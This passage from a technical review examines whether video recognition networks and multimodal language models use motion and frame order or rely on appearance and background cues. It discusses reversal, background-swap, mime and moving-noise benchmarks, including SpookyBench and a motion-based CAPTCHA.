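Xue, Luo and Grauman (2025), in *Seeing the Arrow of Time in Large Multimodal Models*, tried to separate the two. They found that LLaVA-OV-7B, a multimodal language model, lost little or no accuracy on several of eight standard question sets when its frames were in shuffled or reversed order. They then compared eight models on forward and reversed clips from TVBench, and kept the three that combined high accuracy with a large drop. For each question in a wider group of benchmarks, they measured how much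 reversal changed the probabilities that these three models assigned to the possible answers:

$$\mathrm{TDS}=\sum_k p_k \ln\frac{p_k}{\tilde p_k}$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability of answer $k$ for the forward clip and $\tilde p_k$ is its probability for the reversed one. The score is above zero even when reversal changes the model's confidence but not its answer. For example, if reversal changes the probabilities of two answers from 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.6 and 0.4, the model's answer stays the same and the score is 0.02. If reversal changes them to 0.1 and 0.9 instead, the answer changes and the score is 1.03.

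TVBench, Vinoground and TempCompass scored high, while VITATECS, TemporalBench and NExT-QA scored low. Xue and colleagues treat the score as a property of the benchmark. But a low score could also mean that the questions do depend on direction and none of the three models can detect it.

Questions with a known answer for the reversed clip avoid this problem. *ORDO* (2026) uses 457 of them from TOMATO, a benchmark of questions about motion and time. If the right answer for the original clip is "accelerating", for instance, the right answer for the reversed clip is "decelerating". Two standard models gave the right answer for reversed clips only 19.9% and 25.8% of the time. After extra training on order-dependent questions, the figures were 54.5% and 47.3%. Shuffling or reversing the frames lowered the standard models' accuracy on TOMATO by about 9 points, so they were sensitive to order, but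 they seldom gave the answer that matched the reversed order. Keeping pairs of neighbouring frames together during shuffling recovered only about 1.5 points, so the models also gained little from the motion between those frames.

*What Do Verifiable Rewards Teach Video-Language Models About Time?* (2026) found almost no benefit from frame order. Qwen3-VL-8B correctly answered 37.1% of 105 questions about simulated collisions with ordered frames, 40.0% with shuffled frames and 17.1% with no frames. The model clearly used the frames, but these results don't show that it used their order. A test this small could easily miss an advantage of several percentage points, and similar totals can hide individual answers that changed in opposite directions. Across models and datasets, however, 38 of 41 comparisons between ordered and shuffled frames were statistically compatible with no advantage from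 order.

We can learn very little from some null results. *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (2026) shuffled the frames of facial expression videos and found that Qwen3-VL's score on one dataset went from 55.1% to 55.4%. The paper calls this definitive evidence that the model treats a video as an unordered bag of frames. But a model that can use frame order would score the same if any single frame were enough to show the smile. Video-LLaVA's average over eleven emotions went from 8.7% to 8.1%, but it was already no better than guessing, which would give about 9%. The results for MAE-DFER and HiCMAE are more informative. These two self-supervised models, which had first learned to fill in hidden parts of their input, lost a lot of accuracy on shuffled clips, so they evidently used something about the sequence, unless the jerky faces confused them.

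Multimodal language models also complicate the reversal test, because they can infer the order of events from sources other than the pixels. *What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?* identifies two such sources. A model may rely on expectation and describe a reversed clip in the usual order, since glasses usually fall and then break. It may also use the codes that mark each frame's place in the sequence. When the experimenters reversed the images but not the codes, one model followed the codes, while another described the reversed event it was shown. Molmo2 and Qwen3-VL have similar total scores and gain equally from extra frames, and only a test of this kind distinguishes them.

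### Removing the person and changing the background

In *Mimetics*, Weinzaepfel and Rogez also took a 3D network trained on ordinary clips and tested it on their masked Kinetics clips, which have grey boxes over the people. It labelled 74.5% of ordinary clips correctly and 38.7% of the masked ones. The network they had retrained on masked clips got 63.9% of those right, and 65.7% of ordinary clips, although people had been masked in its training clips. The first network's 36-point drop therefore greatly overstates how much information is lost when the people are hidden. The retrained network may have done better on masked clips both because it was used to grey boxes and because it had learned to extract more information from the surroundings.

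In *Enabling Detailed Action Recognition Evaluation Through Video Dataset Augmentation*, Chung, Wu and Russakovsky (2022) altered the validation clips of Kinetics in three ways and tested 74 trained models on them. A segmentation network first marked the pixels that belong to people. For background-only videos, a second network replaced those pixels with a plausible background. For human-only videos, the researchers kept the people and filled the rest with the average colour of the whole dataset, because the average colour of the individual clip would have revealed a green sports field or blue water. For swapped videos, they pasted the people from one clip into the background-only version of another.

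The table gives results for six of the models. The first two columns cover all the clips, and the other columns cover only clips in which people fill between 5% and 50% of every frame.

| Model | Original clip | Person removed | Background from another clip of the same action | Random background: label of the person's action | Random background: label of the background's action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
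| TSN | 71.8% | 49.0% | 60.2% | 13.3% | 28.1% |
| I3D | 73.6% | 52.3% | 64.9% | 17.0% | 29.9% |
| R(2+1)D | 74.2% | 53.0% | 64.5% | 15.8% | 30.3% |
| TimeSformer | 78.0% | 53.9% | 65.3% | 15.6% | 28.8% |
| SlowFast (101 layers) | 78.1% | 56.1% | 69.6% | 18.2% | 33.6% |
| CSN (152 layers, extra training data) | 82.4% | 59.0% | 72.9% | 25.2% | 32.2% |

Every model kept about 70% of its accuracy with the person removed, but only about 30% with only the person visible. When the person was placed on a random background, the 74 models predicted the background's label in 29.5% of cases on average and the person's in 16.8%. The results for TimeSformer, a video transformer, were much like those for the convolutional networks.

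Chung and colleagues define "background" unusually broadly, as everything outside the body, including objects in people's hands. When someone drinks coffee, for example, the mug is separated from the person and stays in the background-only video. The results therefore show that the models relied more on scenes and objects together than on bodies. They do not measure reliance on motion, because a model can also use a body's pose and clothes.

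Kobayashi and colleagues repeated these tests with TimeSformer on the 32 Kinetics classes where *Only Time Can Tell* found that people need the order of the frames. The model still kept 77% of its accuracy when the person was removed. On swapped clips, it predicted the background's label 36.3% of the time and the person's 9.6%. This supports the suspicion that, for these classes, networks learn appearance cues that human viewers overlook.

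The results for models that combine images and language are only slightly better. In *Seeing Beyond the Scene*, Zhou, Chung and Russakovsky (2025) gave InternVL3 swapped clips with five possible answers: the person's action, the background's action and three random ones. The largest version, with 78 billion parameters, chose the person's action in 45.7% of cases and the background's in 48.4%. The 8-billion version chose the person's action less often (40.3%) and the background's about as often (48.8%). With more frames, the models chose the person's action more often and the background's less often.

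The answer format strongly affects such figures. Slow-Only, a 3D network, gave the person's label 11.7% of the time with all 400 Kinetics labels as options, but 35.8% with the five options. The background also matters. CLIP, an image model given only the middle frame, assigned the label "presenting weather forecast" to 89% of the clips with a weather forecast background, but assigned "playing clarinet" to none of the clips with a clarinet player's background. People present the forecast in front of a map but play the clarinet in many different places.

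### Mimed actions

Mimed actions provide a test that needs no video editing. Weinzaepfel and Rogez collected 713 YouTube clips in which people mime one of 50 Kinetics actions, and checked that a human viewer could recognise each one. Their 3D network labelled 8.6% of the clips correctly from frames, and an equivalent network labelled 11.8% correctly from optical flow. In one clip, someone mimes playing the piano on a cloth-covered table. The frame network labelled it "massage back", perhaps because the table looks like a massage table, while the flow network correctly labelled it "playing piano".

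The best result, 14.2%, came from a small network that takes features from a pose detector and combines them over 32 frames. It scored only 32.8% on ordinary Kinetics clips, so its accuracy fell by a much smaller proportion than the frame network's. But pose is an appearance cue, so the result on mimes doesn't necessarily show that the network uses motion.

The frame network did better on actions that involve a small object or none (11.2%) than on those with a large object (6.7%). Weinzaepfel and Rogez explain that a toothbrush is barely visible in most training clips, so the network has to learn from the face and hands, which are still visible when someone mimes the action. An accordion, by contrast, is clearly visible, and the network classified none of the mimed accordion clips correctly.

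The very low scores have other causes too. Mime artists exaggerate, and the pose-based network scored 5.4% on their clips but 17.8% on those of other people. The 400 labels also include many near-duplicates, such as eating various kinds of food, which are hard to tell apart when there is no food. When Zhou and colleagues tested networks on the same dataset with only five options, Slow-Only scored 57.6% and the largest InternVL3 scored 66.6%. So networks get useful information from mimes, but not enough to pick one label out of 400.

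### SCUBA and SCUFO

A new background can show whether a network depends on the old one, but if the network still gets the label right, it may have used either the person's movement or the violin in their hands. Li, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating and Evaluating Static Bias of Action Representations*, separated these possibilities with two linked sets of videos. (They are a different group from the makers of Diving48.)

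They start with an ordinary clip of, say, archery, and a mask $m_t$ for each frame $x_t$ that is 1 on the moving foreground, mainly the person, and 0 elsewhere. They then choose a still image $z$ as the new background and combine the two:

$$\hat{x}_t=m_t\,x_t+(1-m_t)\,z$$

In a SCUBA (static cues in the background) video, the archer draws the bow as before, but in front of an unrelated still picture. Li and colleagues make the matching SCUFO (static cues in the foreground) video by picking one frame of the SCUBA video at random and repeating it for the whole clip, so the archer is visible but doesn't move.

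A network that relies on the original background should fail on SCUBA, so a low score there suggests background bias. SCUFO removes the original background and all motion. A correct label must then come from the archer's appearance in a single frame, so a high score suggests foreground bias. To estimate how much motion contributes, Li and colleagues count the clips that a network gets right on SCUBA but wrong on SCUFO. The table shows their results for Kinetics.

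| Network | Original | SCUBA | SCUFO | Right on SCUBA, wrong on SCUFO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSM | 71.1% | 37.4% | 17.2% | 22.8% |
| Swin-T | 74.0% | 41.7% | 18.2% | 25.9% |
| UniformerV2 | 87.8% | 68.5% | 44.0% | 27.0% |

TSM is an image network that shifts some of its features between neighbouring frames, Swin-T is a small video transformer, and UniformerV2 is a larger model that builds on CLIP. Most of UniformerV2's advantage comes from recognising what people look like while they do something, although judged by SCUBA alone it seems to have largely overcome background bias. Subtracting the last column from the SCUBA score shows that it still recognised 41.5% of the clips after they were frozen. That is about three fifths of its successes on SCUBA, compared with about two fifths for the other two networks.

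The last column can understate or overstate how much a network relies on motion. It would show no use of motion for a network that could recognise the archer equally well by appearance or by movement. But the moving clip shows many poses and the frozen one a single random pose, so a network could be right on the first and wrong on the second without using motion.

Foreground bias also varies with the dataset. On UCF101, TSM scored 94.6% on the original clips, 25.6% on SCUBA and 4.2% on SCUFO, so it relied very little on the still figure.

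Li and colleagues also added a frozen cut-out of a different person to SCUBA videos with a striped background, for example a motionless tennis player beside a golfer swinging a club. This lowered Swin-T's accuracy on HMDB51 by about five points. When they restricted Swin-T's predictions to the two figures' labels, it predicted the moving figure's label in 85.0% of cases on HMDB51, 81.9% on UCF101 and 72.8% on Kinetics. These networks therefore give weight to the moving figure, although they may also have predicted the frozen figure's label less often because a random frame can be a poor example of its action.

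### A dancer in front of a swimming pool

An experimenter can cut a dancer out of a studio video, paste her in front of a swimming pool, and make a frozen version of the result. The experimenter then has to interpret a network's labels for the moving and frozen versions together.

| Moving clip | Frozen clip | What this implies |
|---|---|---|
| "dancing" | "dancing" | Her costume or pose was enough to outweigh the pool. Motion may have helped, but the network didn't need it. |
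| "dancing" | Another label | The network needed more than this frame, either her movement or a more typical pose from another moment. |
| "swimming" | "swimming" | The pool outweighed the dancer. The network may still have detected the dance and given it less weight. |
| "swimming" | "dancing" | The movement counted against the right label, perhaps because her arms move as if in a swimming stroke. |
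| "tai chi" | Any label | The pool did not decide the label. The network may have misread her movement, or the editing may have disturbed it. |

Pasting the dancer into a different dance studio would help explain the last case. If the network still doesn't label her "dancing", the cutting and pasting probably caused the failure, but if it now does, the pool was the cause.

### Whether the editing itself causes the errors

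Editing a video to remove one cue also changes other things. A dancer pasted into a video of a pool has a jagged outline and lighting that doesn't match the scene, and if the mask covers only her body, the scarf she was waving disappears. A network might fail on such a clip even if it normally relies on her movement.

Chung and colleagues control for this by pasting the figure onto backgrounds from other clips of the same action, which also creates pasted edges. SlowFast scored 78.1% on the original clips, 69.6% with such a background and 18.2% with a random one, so pasting lowers accuracy far less than changing the scene does. The control is incomplete because a matching background is itself a strong cue, so the network could have reached much of the 69.6% without recognising the damaged figure.

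Li and colleagues had online workers check whether the moving parts of the SCUBA videos still showed the labelled action. The workers confirmed that they did in 96% of the videos from UCF101, 86% from HMDB51 and 85% from Kinetics. They already knew the label, which makes their task much easier than choosing one of 400 labels. Li and colleagues also trained a classifier on scene features alone. Its accuracy was six to eight times lower on the Kinetics SCUBA videos than on the originals, so the edit had removed most of the scene cues. The UCF101 masks are boxes around people, so they leave some of the original background in place.

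The kind of background made only a modest difference. TSM scored 40.4% on Kinetics figures in front of photographs, 37.4% in front of computer-generated paintings and 34.3% in front of wavy stripes. If strangeness were the main cause of the errors, a person should be much harder to recognise in front of stripes than in front of a photograph. All three versions have pasted edges, though, so this comparison can't show whether the edges caused errors.

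Human-only videos are the most questionable test, because a person on a plain coloured background is unlike anything in the training data. Kobayashi and colleagues suspect that this distorted their results and conclude that the score may not be a suitable measure of bias.

The unnatural look of edited clips can explain why a network makes mistakes, but not why those mistakes so often match the background. If the errors were random, a network choosing among 400 labels would name the background's action in about one clip in 400. Chung and colleagues' models did so in nearly 30% of cases. More than half of the clips with swapped backgrounds got neither the person's label nor the background's, and the editing may well have caused those errors.

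Unedited videos give an independent check on swapped clips. Across models, scores on swapped clips correlate strongly with scores on real mimes, so they reflect more than a reaction to pasted edges. Li and colleagues also tested their networks on ARAS, a set of real videos of Kinetics actions in unusual places. TSM scored 57.9% and Swin-T 60.2%, about 13 points less than on ordinary clips, compared with drops of more than 30 points on SCUBA. The two drops are not directly comparable, because ARAS contains different clips and a rare scene may still offer some clues to the action. But the size of the gap suggests that SCUBA scores exaggerate how badly these networks would do on real videos of actions in unusual places.

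## Tests with moving noise, where no single frame shows the action

Cutting a person out of a video, freezing them or changing the background removes only some appearance cues. Appearance-free videos remove more, because each frame alone is random noise. Ilic and colleagues made an appearance-free version of every clip in UCF101 and called the result the Appearance Free Dataset, or AFD101.

### From a real clip to moving noise

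The conversion has three steps.

1. A program gives every pixel of the first frame a random colour, independently of all the others.
2. RAFT, a neural network that estimates optical flow, computes the flow between each pair of neighbouring frames in the real clip.
3. The program moves the noise pixels along these arrows to make the next noise frame, and repeats this for each later pair. A pixel that arrives at an occupied place replaces the one that was there. If a pixel leaves a gap, the program fills it with a value from the first noise frame.

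A row of six grey pixels illustrates the effect. Pixels 2 and 3 show an arm that moves one pixel to the right, and the other four show a wall.

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First noise frame | 5 | 8 | 1 | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Flow in the real clip | 0 | +1 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second noise frame | 5 | 8 | 8 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Change | 0 | 0 | +7 | −5 | 0 | 0 |

Neither noise frame shows where the arm is, but the two frames differ only at pixels 3 and 4, where the arm has just arrived.

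In real videos, the arrows rarely end exactly on a pixel, so Ilic and colleagues moved each value whole to the nearest one. Blending neighbouring values gave worse results, and the worst alternatives they tried made the moving person's outline visible in single frames. Blending probably reveals the outline because the average of two random values tends to be closer to mid-grey than either value, so a moving region loses contrast.

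To check that single frames were uninformative, Ilic and colleagues repeated their single-frame baseline on the noise. ResNet50's accuracy fell from 65.6% to 1.1%, close to the 1.0% expected from guessing. This shows that a standard image classifier could not recognize the actions from single frames, which is slightly weaker than showing that the frames contain no information about them. If the program fills each gap with the value that the first noise frame had at the same place, the wall behind a moving arm regains its old pattern while a copy of that pattern moves with the arm. A single frame would then contain the same patch twice, although an image network is unlikely to detect the repetition.

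### The outline that optical flow restores

Ilic and colleagues also trained ResNet50 on single pictures of optical flow, and it labelled 29.4% of them correctly. In their printed examples, the outlines in the flow are enough to recognise violin playing and knitting. Each flow picture comes from two frames and also contains the speed and direction of the movement, so the 29.4% does not measure shape alone.

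The noise videos remove shape from each frame but not from the video as a whole, so a person or network that succeeds on them may still be using shape. Computing the flow recovers a silhouette of the moving body (form from motion), at least when the camera is still and the background noise doesn't move. The viewer may then recognise a push-up by matching the silhouette's successive poses (form over time).

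### Networks trained on the noise

Ilic and colleagues trained each network once on ordinary videos and once on noise videos. Most networks started from weights learned on still images. MViT did not learn when started from those weights, so they started it from weights learned on Kinetics. The table shows the scores of most of their networks on all 101 actions.

| Network | Frames per clip | UCF101 | AFD101 |
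|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 1 | 65.6% | 1.1% |
| MViT | 16 | 82.9% | 39.8% |
| C2D | 8 | 77.4% | 42.6% |
| I3D | 8 | 67.8% | 43.3% |
| I3D, given optical flow only | 8 | 54.5% | 44.4% |
| Fast pathway of SlowFast | 32 | 50.5% | 45.9% |
| X3D-XS | 4 | 79.8% | 43.2% |
| X3D-S | 13 | 80.8% | 56.9% |
| X3D-M | 16 | 81.5% | 58.2% |
| E2S-X3D | 16, plus 13 of flow | 85.7% | 73.9% |

X3D is a family of compact 3D convolutional networks, and E2S-X3D is Ilic and colleagues' own design.

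They use the gap between the two scores as a sign of how well a network handles dynamic information, and single out the Fast pathway because it loses only 4.6 points. But it loses so little mainly because it scores poorly on ordinary videos. X3D-M loses 23.3 points and still labels many more noise videos correctly than the Fast pathway does. The score on noise is a better measure than the gap of what an architecture can learn from motion, since the two scores come from separately trained copies of the network.

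X3D-XS and X3D-S take frames of the same size, but X3D-XS takes 4 and X3D-S takes 13. The extra frames add one point on ordinary UCF101 videos and 13.7 points on the noise videos. This suggests that four frames spread over an ordinary clip contain nearly everything this kind of network can use, whereas on noise it benefits from frames sampled more closely in time.

Ilic and colleagues conclude that optical flow, or something equally descriptive, does not emerge in any of the networks they tested. Their results for X3D-S support this, since it scored 69.8% on five actions from the noise pixels and 80.3% from optical flow. The I3D results fit the conclusion less well, because flow improved its score on all 101 actions by only 1.1 points. Either I3D extracts nearly as much from the pixels as flow provides, or some other part of the network limits its score.

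### A flow network tested on flow-made videos

E2S-X3D returns to the two-stream design. An X3D-M processes the frames, an X3D-S processes optical flow, and a final layer combines their outputs. It scored 90.8% on the five exercises of AFD5, one percentage point above the average of ten people. The network had trained on thousands of labelled noise clips, while the people had practised on only 20.

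The human participants scored 98.9% on ordinary clips and 89.8% on noise clips. They took longer on the noise clips, except for jumping jacks, and the clips they most often got wrong had sudden, fast camera movements. When the camera pans or zooms, the background noise moves too, so the body no longer stands out as the only thing moving.

To rule out that E2S-X3D does well only because it combines two networks, Ilic and colleagues gave both streams ordinary frames instead of flow. Accuracy fell by 10.6 points on UCF101, to about 75%, and by 30.7 points on AFD101, to about 43%. Both scores are lower than those of a single X3D-M, so adding the second stream reduced accuracy, perhaps because the larger network was harder to train. This makes the control a poor estimate of how doubling a network normally affects accuracy.

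The test is also partly circular, because E2S-X3D computes flow with RAFT, the same program that made the noise videos. If RAFT missed a fast hand in the original clip, the hand is missing from the noise version. The movements that remain are of the kind RAFT produces, so RAFT may recover them more easily than another estimator would. This advantage isn't enough by itself to produce a high score, since I3D and an older two-stream network also received RAFT flow and scored only 44.4% and 29.3% on AFD101. Remaking the videos with another estimator would show how much of E2S-X3D's 73.9% depends on using RAFT for both steps.

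### How C2D can score 42.6%

C2D did better on the noise than MViT, and much better than R(2+1)D (28.9%), which has filters dedicated to time. This is the most surprising result in the table because C2D's filters cover one frame at a time, like those of ResNet50, which scored 1.1%.

Averaging complete descriptions of single frames could not easily produce this result, since no description on its own says anything about the action. C2D must combine frames at an earlier stage. Ilic and colleagues do not explain its score, so what follows is an inference from how such networks are usually built. Between two early layers, they often keep only the largest value that a feature reaches over a few neighbouring frames. Suppose a feature varies randomly between 0 and 1. On a motionless wall it has the same value in three frames, so the largest is 0.5 on average. On a moving arm it takes three different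 values. If these are independent, the expected maximum is

$$E[\max(v_1,v_2,v_3)]=\tfrac{3}{4}$$

The arm therefore comes out brighter than the wall, and the later layers receive a silhouette that they can treat like an ordinary image.

The largest of three values does not depend on their order, so a network could use this method without detecting the direction of movement. Ilic and colleagues list C2D among the attention-based networks, so their version may also have compared frames through attention. If either explanation is right, a good score on AFD101 may show little more than that a network can find where something moves. Shuffling neighbouring frames of the noise videos would help test this.

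### People and networks without practice on noise

Kumar and Giese used the five exercises of AFD5 for their zero-shot test of both people and networks.

A second set of videos, AFF5, was added because AFD5 leaves the background noise still, which lets the body's outline appear. Each AFF5 video has 500 dots on a black background, which move with the optical flow that RAFT estimates from the real clip. A dot disappears after eight frames, or when it leaves the picture, and reappears at a random place. About 60 dots jump in an average frame, so much of the flicker is unrelated to the body. This weakens form from motion but doesn't eliminate it, because when the camera is still, a dot on the wall stays in place for its eight frames while a dot on the arm moves.

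Twenty-two people learned the five actions from 20 ordinary clips. They then labelled 75 ordinary test clips, followed by the dense-noise and sparse-dot versions of the same 75, without feedback. The networks started from Kinetics weights and trained further on 409 ordinary clips of the five actions. Random guessing would give 20% accuracy.

| | Ordinary (UCF5) | Dense noise (AFD5) | Sparse dots (AFF5) |
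|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98.9% | 84.0% | 78.7% |
| MViTv2 | 100% | 26.8% | 20.9% |
| SlowFast | 90.9% | 30.5% | 21.8% |
| DINOv3, frames averaged | 80.7% | 24.1% | 20.3% |
| E2S-X3D | 99.7% | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| CG2-X3D | 94.8% | 68.4% | 64.3% |
| CG2-X3D without its gate | 96.4% | 60.7% | 33.5% |
| CG2-X3D, flow stream only | 76.9% | 67.6% | 60.9% |
| CG2-X3D, frame stream only | 95.5% | 24.9% | 19.7% |

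DINOv3, an image model, processed each frame separately, and a simple classifier labelled each clip from the average of the frame features. This method scored 80.7% on ordinary clips, although Ilic and colleagues had picked these five actions because single frames of them are easy to confuse. Networks could therefore do well on the training clips without learning much about motion.

The human scores are impressive but probably a little high. The participants had just labelled the ordinary version of every test clip, so they could sometimes have recognised a clip by a jerk of the camera. They would still have needed to see the motion, but this would be easier than recognising the action in a new video. Kumar and Giese suggest using new clips in future. They also chose the 75 clips for people in advance to avoid very easy and very hard ones, whereas the networks were tested on all 174 clips.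 The gap between people and networks is therefore approximate.

The order of the two noise types made no detectable difference. People who saw the dense noise first scored 85.3% on it and 80.4% on the dots, while the other group scored 82.7% and 77.1%. Most people found the dots slightly harder, as expected if the background in AFD5 had helped them see the body. The drop was only about five points, so they didn't depend on a perfectly still background. Part of the drop may also be due to AFF5 having far fewer dots than AFD5 has noise pixels.

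### The coherence gate

Kumar and Giese designed CG2-X3D to close the gap. Like E2S-X3D, it has one stream for frames and one for optical flow, but it computes flow with Farnebäck's method, a classical algorithm, instead of RAFT. A "coherence gate" then darkens the parts of the flow image where neighbouring motion vectors differ. The design follows the Gestalt principle of common fate, which holds that people see things that move together as belonging together.

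Let $\mathbf{f}_t(\mathbf{y})$ be the arrow at pixel $\mathbf{y}$ and $m_t(\mathbf{y})$ its length. The gate reduces all arrows to roughly the same length, averages them over a square of 9 × 9 pixels around the pixel $\mathbf{x}$, and measures how long the average is:

$$c_t(\mathbf{x})=\left\lVert\frac{1}{81}\sum_{\mathbf{y}}\frac{\mathbf{f}_t(\mathbf{y})}{m_t(\mathbf{y})+\varepsilon}\right\rVert$$

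The tiny constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. If all 81 arrows point to the right, $c$ is 1. If half point to the right and half to the left, they cancel out and $c$ is 0. If the 81 directions are random and independent, $c$ is about 0.1 on average.

The gate treats any coherence below 0.3 as zero and stretches the rest to fill the range from 0 to 1:

$$s_t=\max\left(0,\frac{c_t-0.3}{0.7}\right)$$

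It then combines this with $r_t$, the speed at that pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, and smooths the result over time:

$$g_t=0.8\,g_{t-1}+0.2\,r_t\,s_t^{\beta}$$

The exponent $\beta$ sets how strongly the gate suppresses partly coherent motion, and the program treats very slow movement as zero. Finally, the program multiplies the brightness of the flow picture by $g_t$. When a fast, fully coherent movement begins where there was none before, the gate reaches 0.2 after one frame and 0.83 after eight, so a brief flash stays dim while a steadily moving arm becomes bright.

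Without the gate, accuracy fell from 64.3% to 33.5% on the sparse dots, but only from 68.4% to 60.7% on dense noise. The smaller loss fits the gate's purpose of removing flicker, because dense noise has far less of it. The gate may have slightly reduced accuracy on ordinary clips, but the 1.6-point difference is within the variation between training runs.

Kumar and Giese call the test strictly zero-shot because they did not use the noise videos for training or for tuning the gate's settings. But they included the gate specifically to suppress flickering background dots, and AFF5 is full of them. A kind of distraction they did not design for would be a harder test.

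Nearly all of CG2-X3D's success on noise came from the flow stream, since the frame stream alone scored close to chance. A fixed algorithm computed the flow, so the network didn't have to learn to find motion in ordinary clips. It learned to classify flow images, and that carried over to noise. Some of these images may also show the body's outline, so even the 64.3% result doesn't prove that the network recognises movement itself.

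The comparison with E2S-X3D is also relevant to the worry about circularity. CG2-X3D without its gate scored 60.7% on dense noise with Farnebäck flow, while E2S-X3D, whose published design uses RAFT, scored 52.4%. If the match between RAFT and the stimuli gave a large advantage, we would expect E2S-X3D to score higher. But the two networks differ in other ways, and E2S-X3D did better on the sparse dots.

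### Networks that measure motion and still fail on dots

MViTv2 did no better than guessing on the sparse dots, but this does not prove that it ignores motion in ordinary videos, because networks built only to measure motion fail in much the same way.

In *Object segmentation from common fate*, Tangemann, Kümmerer and Bethge (2024) tested 40 trained optical flow models. They passed each model's flow to a second network, trained to mark the moving object in 901 computer-generated videos of everyday things. They then tested the pair on new videos of this kind and on random-dot versions of them, with 500 dots that lasted eight frames. The score is the area where the predicted and true objects overlap, divided by the total area they cover, so 1 is perfect.

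| Motion estimator | Ordinary videos | Random dots |
|---|---|---|
| FlowFormer++ (best on ordinary videos) | 0.908 | 0.092 |
| RAFT (its best result on dots) | 0.886 | 0.132 |
| GMFlow (best flow model on dots) | 0.885 | 0.381 |
| Motion energy | 0.759 | 0.600 |

The second network in this set-up sees only the flow, so FlowFormer++ must have captured the object's motion very well in ordinary videos, yet it failed on the dots. MViTv2 could likewise use motion in ordinary videos and still fail on AFF5. Its failure therefore shows only that any motion detection it learned does not carry over to dots.

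The likely reason is that these flow models measure motion by way of appearance. They compute a description of each frame and look for matching descriptions in the next. Descriptions learned from ordinary textures may be useless for dots. Tangemann and colleagues describe a "substantial entanglement" between motion estimation and appearance.

Simoncelli and Heeger published the motion energy model in 1998 to explain the responses of neurons in MT, a region of the visual cortex that handles motion. Like the SlowFast paper, the model treats motion as orientation in space-time. Its filters work directly on pixels, and each responds to a particular orientation. A second stage combines their responses, because a single filter's response isn't enough to determine exactly which way a pattern is moving.

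Tangemann and colleagues wrote this model as a small convolutional network, so they could also train its weights. With the original weights, it scored 0.759 on ordinary videos and 0.600 on dots. After they fine-tuned its main filters, it scored 0.804 on ordinary videos but only 0.468 on dots. When they trained all its layers from scratch, it scored 0.593 on ordinary videos and 0.027 on dots. The architecture can therefore handle dots, but training on ordinary videos produced weights that handled them less well than the original ones.

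They compared the models with twelve people in a simpler task. A shape made of moving dots crossed the screen for one second, and participants then chose between two shapes. People did better than every optical flow model, but the motion energy model matched them. A later model, *GenMatter* (2026), also comes close to human perception of random dots. Across 27 stimuli, its performance accounted for 86% of the variation in people's accuracy.

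Motion energy was not enough to recognise actions in dots, however. Kumar and Giese replaced the flow and gate in their network with Tangemann and colleagues' version of the motion energy model. The modified network scored 66.8% on dense noise, almost as much as CG2-X3D, but only 24.5% on sparse dots. The low score on dots is odd, since both studies used the same number of dots with the same lifetime. But Tangemann and colleagues' task, finding one solid object, is easier than naming an exercise, and they trained their second network specifically to separate the object from the background. Without the gate, nothing in Kumar and Giese's network removed flicker, which probably explains much of the failure.

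Kumar and Giese cite recordings from the macaque visual cortex that suggest primate vision handles moving-noise videos better than current networks do.

### Words and objects hidden in noise

For multimodal language models, researchers have hidden words and pictures in noise instead of exercises. Upadhyay, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Time Blindness*, introduced SpookyBench, a set of 451 videos. It contains 210 words, 184 images of objects and 57 moving scenes. To hide a word, a program fills the letters with one random pattern and the background with another, and slides the two in opposite directions. With a mask $M$ that is 1 inside the letters, speed $v$ and picture height $h$, the frame at time $t$ is

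$$F_t(x,y)=\begin{cases}N_{\mathrm{fg}}(x,\,(y+vt)\bmod h) & \text{if } M(x,y)=1\\ N_{\mathrm{bg}}(x,\,(y-vt)\bmod h) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The letters and background move at the same speed and differ only in direction, so detecting where something changes isn't enough, and the shortcut suggested for C2D would fail. The moving scenes are easier in this respect because their background stays still, as in AFD5.

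Six people identified about 98% of what the videos showed, while every model, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0%. The models had to answer in their own words, so guessing would also score close to 0%, and the result doesn't show how near their answers were to the correct ones. Upadhyay and colleagues also tested whether the models failed because they sampled too few frames. People's accuracy fell from 95.6% at 30 frames per second to 59.4% at ten and 0% at one, but the four models in this test scored 0% at every rate.

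To find out which step fails, Upadhyay and colleagues computed optical flow with Farnebäck's method and drew the boundaries between areas that moved differently onto the noisy frames. GPT-4o then scored 59.1% and Qwen2-VL-7B 51.5%. The models can evidently name the shapes once the boundaries are drawn, so they fail at extracting the shapes from the movement. The boundaries hardly helped on the moving scenes, which are the closest to action recognition. There, GPT-4o scored 3.5% and Qwen2-VL-7B 1.8%.

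Upadhyay and colleagues conclude that the architectures cannot do the task. They trained two models further on up to 1,100 noise videos, and both still scored 0%. They also trained V-JEPA 2 and DINOv3 to detect only whether a video contained a hidden shape, a task where guessing is right 50% of the time. After 80 rounds of training on 100 videos, these two models classified 52.3% and 52.7% of those same videos correctly.

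That last result suggests a problem other than insensitivity to motion, because a large network can usually memorise 100 training videos, if only by their individual noise patterns. The specks were one to three pixels wide in videos of 960 × 540 pixels, but the networks received clips of 256 × 256. If the experimenters shrank the whole picture, each new pixel would cover about eight old ones, and the finest noise would blur into grey. This is an inference, but X3D-M reached 58.2% on AFD101, so at least some video networks can learn from moving noise.

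*Time Blindness* also contradicts itself. It reports a score of 0% for every model on every category, but elsewhere it reports that detection of hidden words jumps from about 0% to 85.7% once the signal is strong enough relative to the noise. The standard models may well fail on the standard videos, but the claim that no current architecture can do better needs stronger evidence.

Newer models have done no better in a harder setting. In *Invisible in Space, Visible in Time*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) turned hidden motion into a CAPTCHA, a test websites use to tell people from programs. Their 600 puzzles show drifting text, rotating objects, or human actions made of a few moving points, all among other moving dots. Each puzzle is a looping three-second video with six possible answers. People got 99.6% right. The best AI agent, a model that operates a web browser, got 16.8%, barely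 above the 16.7% expected from guessing. The agents used models including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

The agents saw the puzzles through screenshots, each a single frame. If an agent takes one every few seconds, it may never receive the motion, much like the people who watched SpookyBench at one frame per second. Zhang and colleagues made a version without the background dots and conclude from it that the main difficulty is camouflage, not the browser or the answer format. But without those dots, one screenshot can show the word or object, so an agent could solve many of these puzzles without motion. The comparison therefore can't distinguish an agent that fails to perceive motion from one that never received it.

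## Tests with point-light displays

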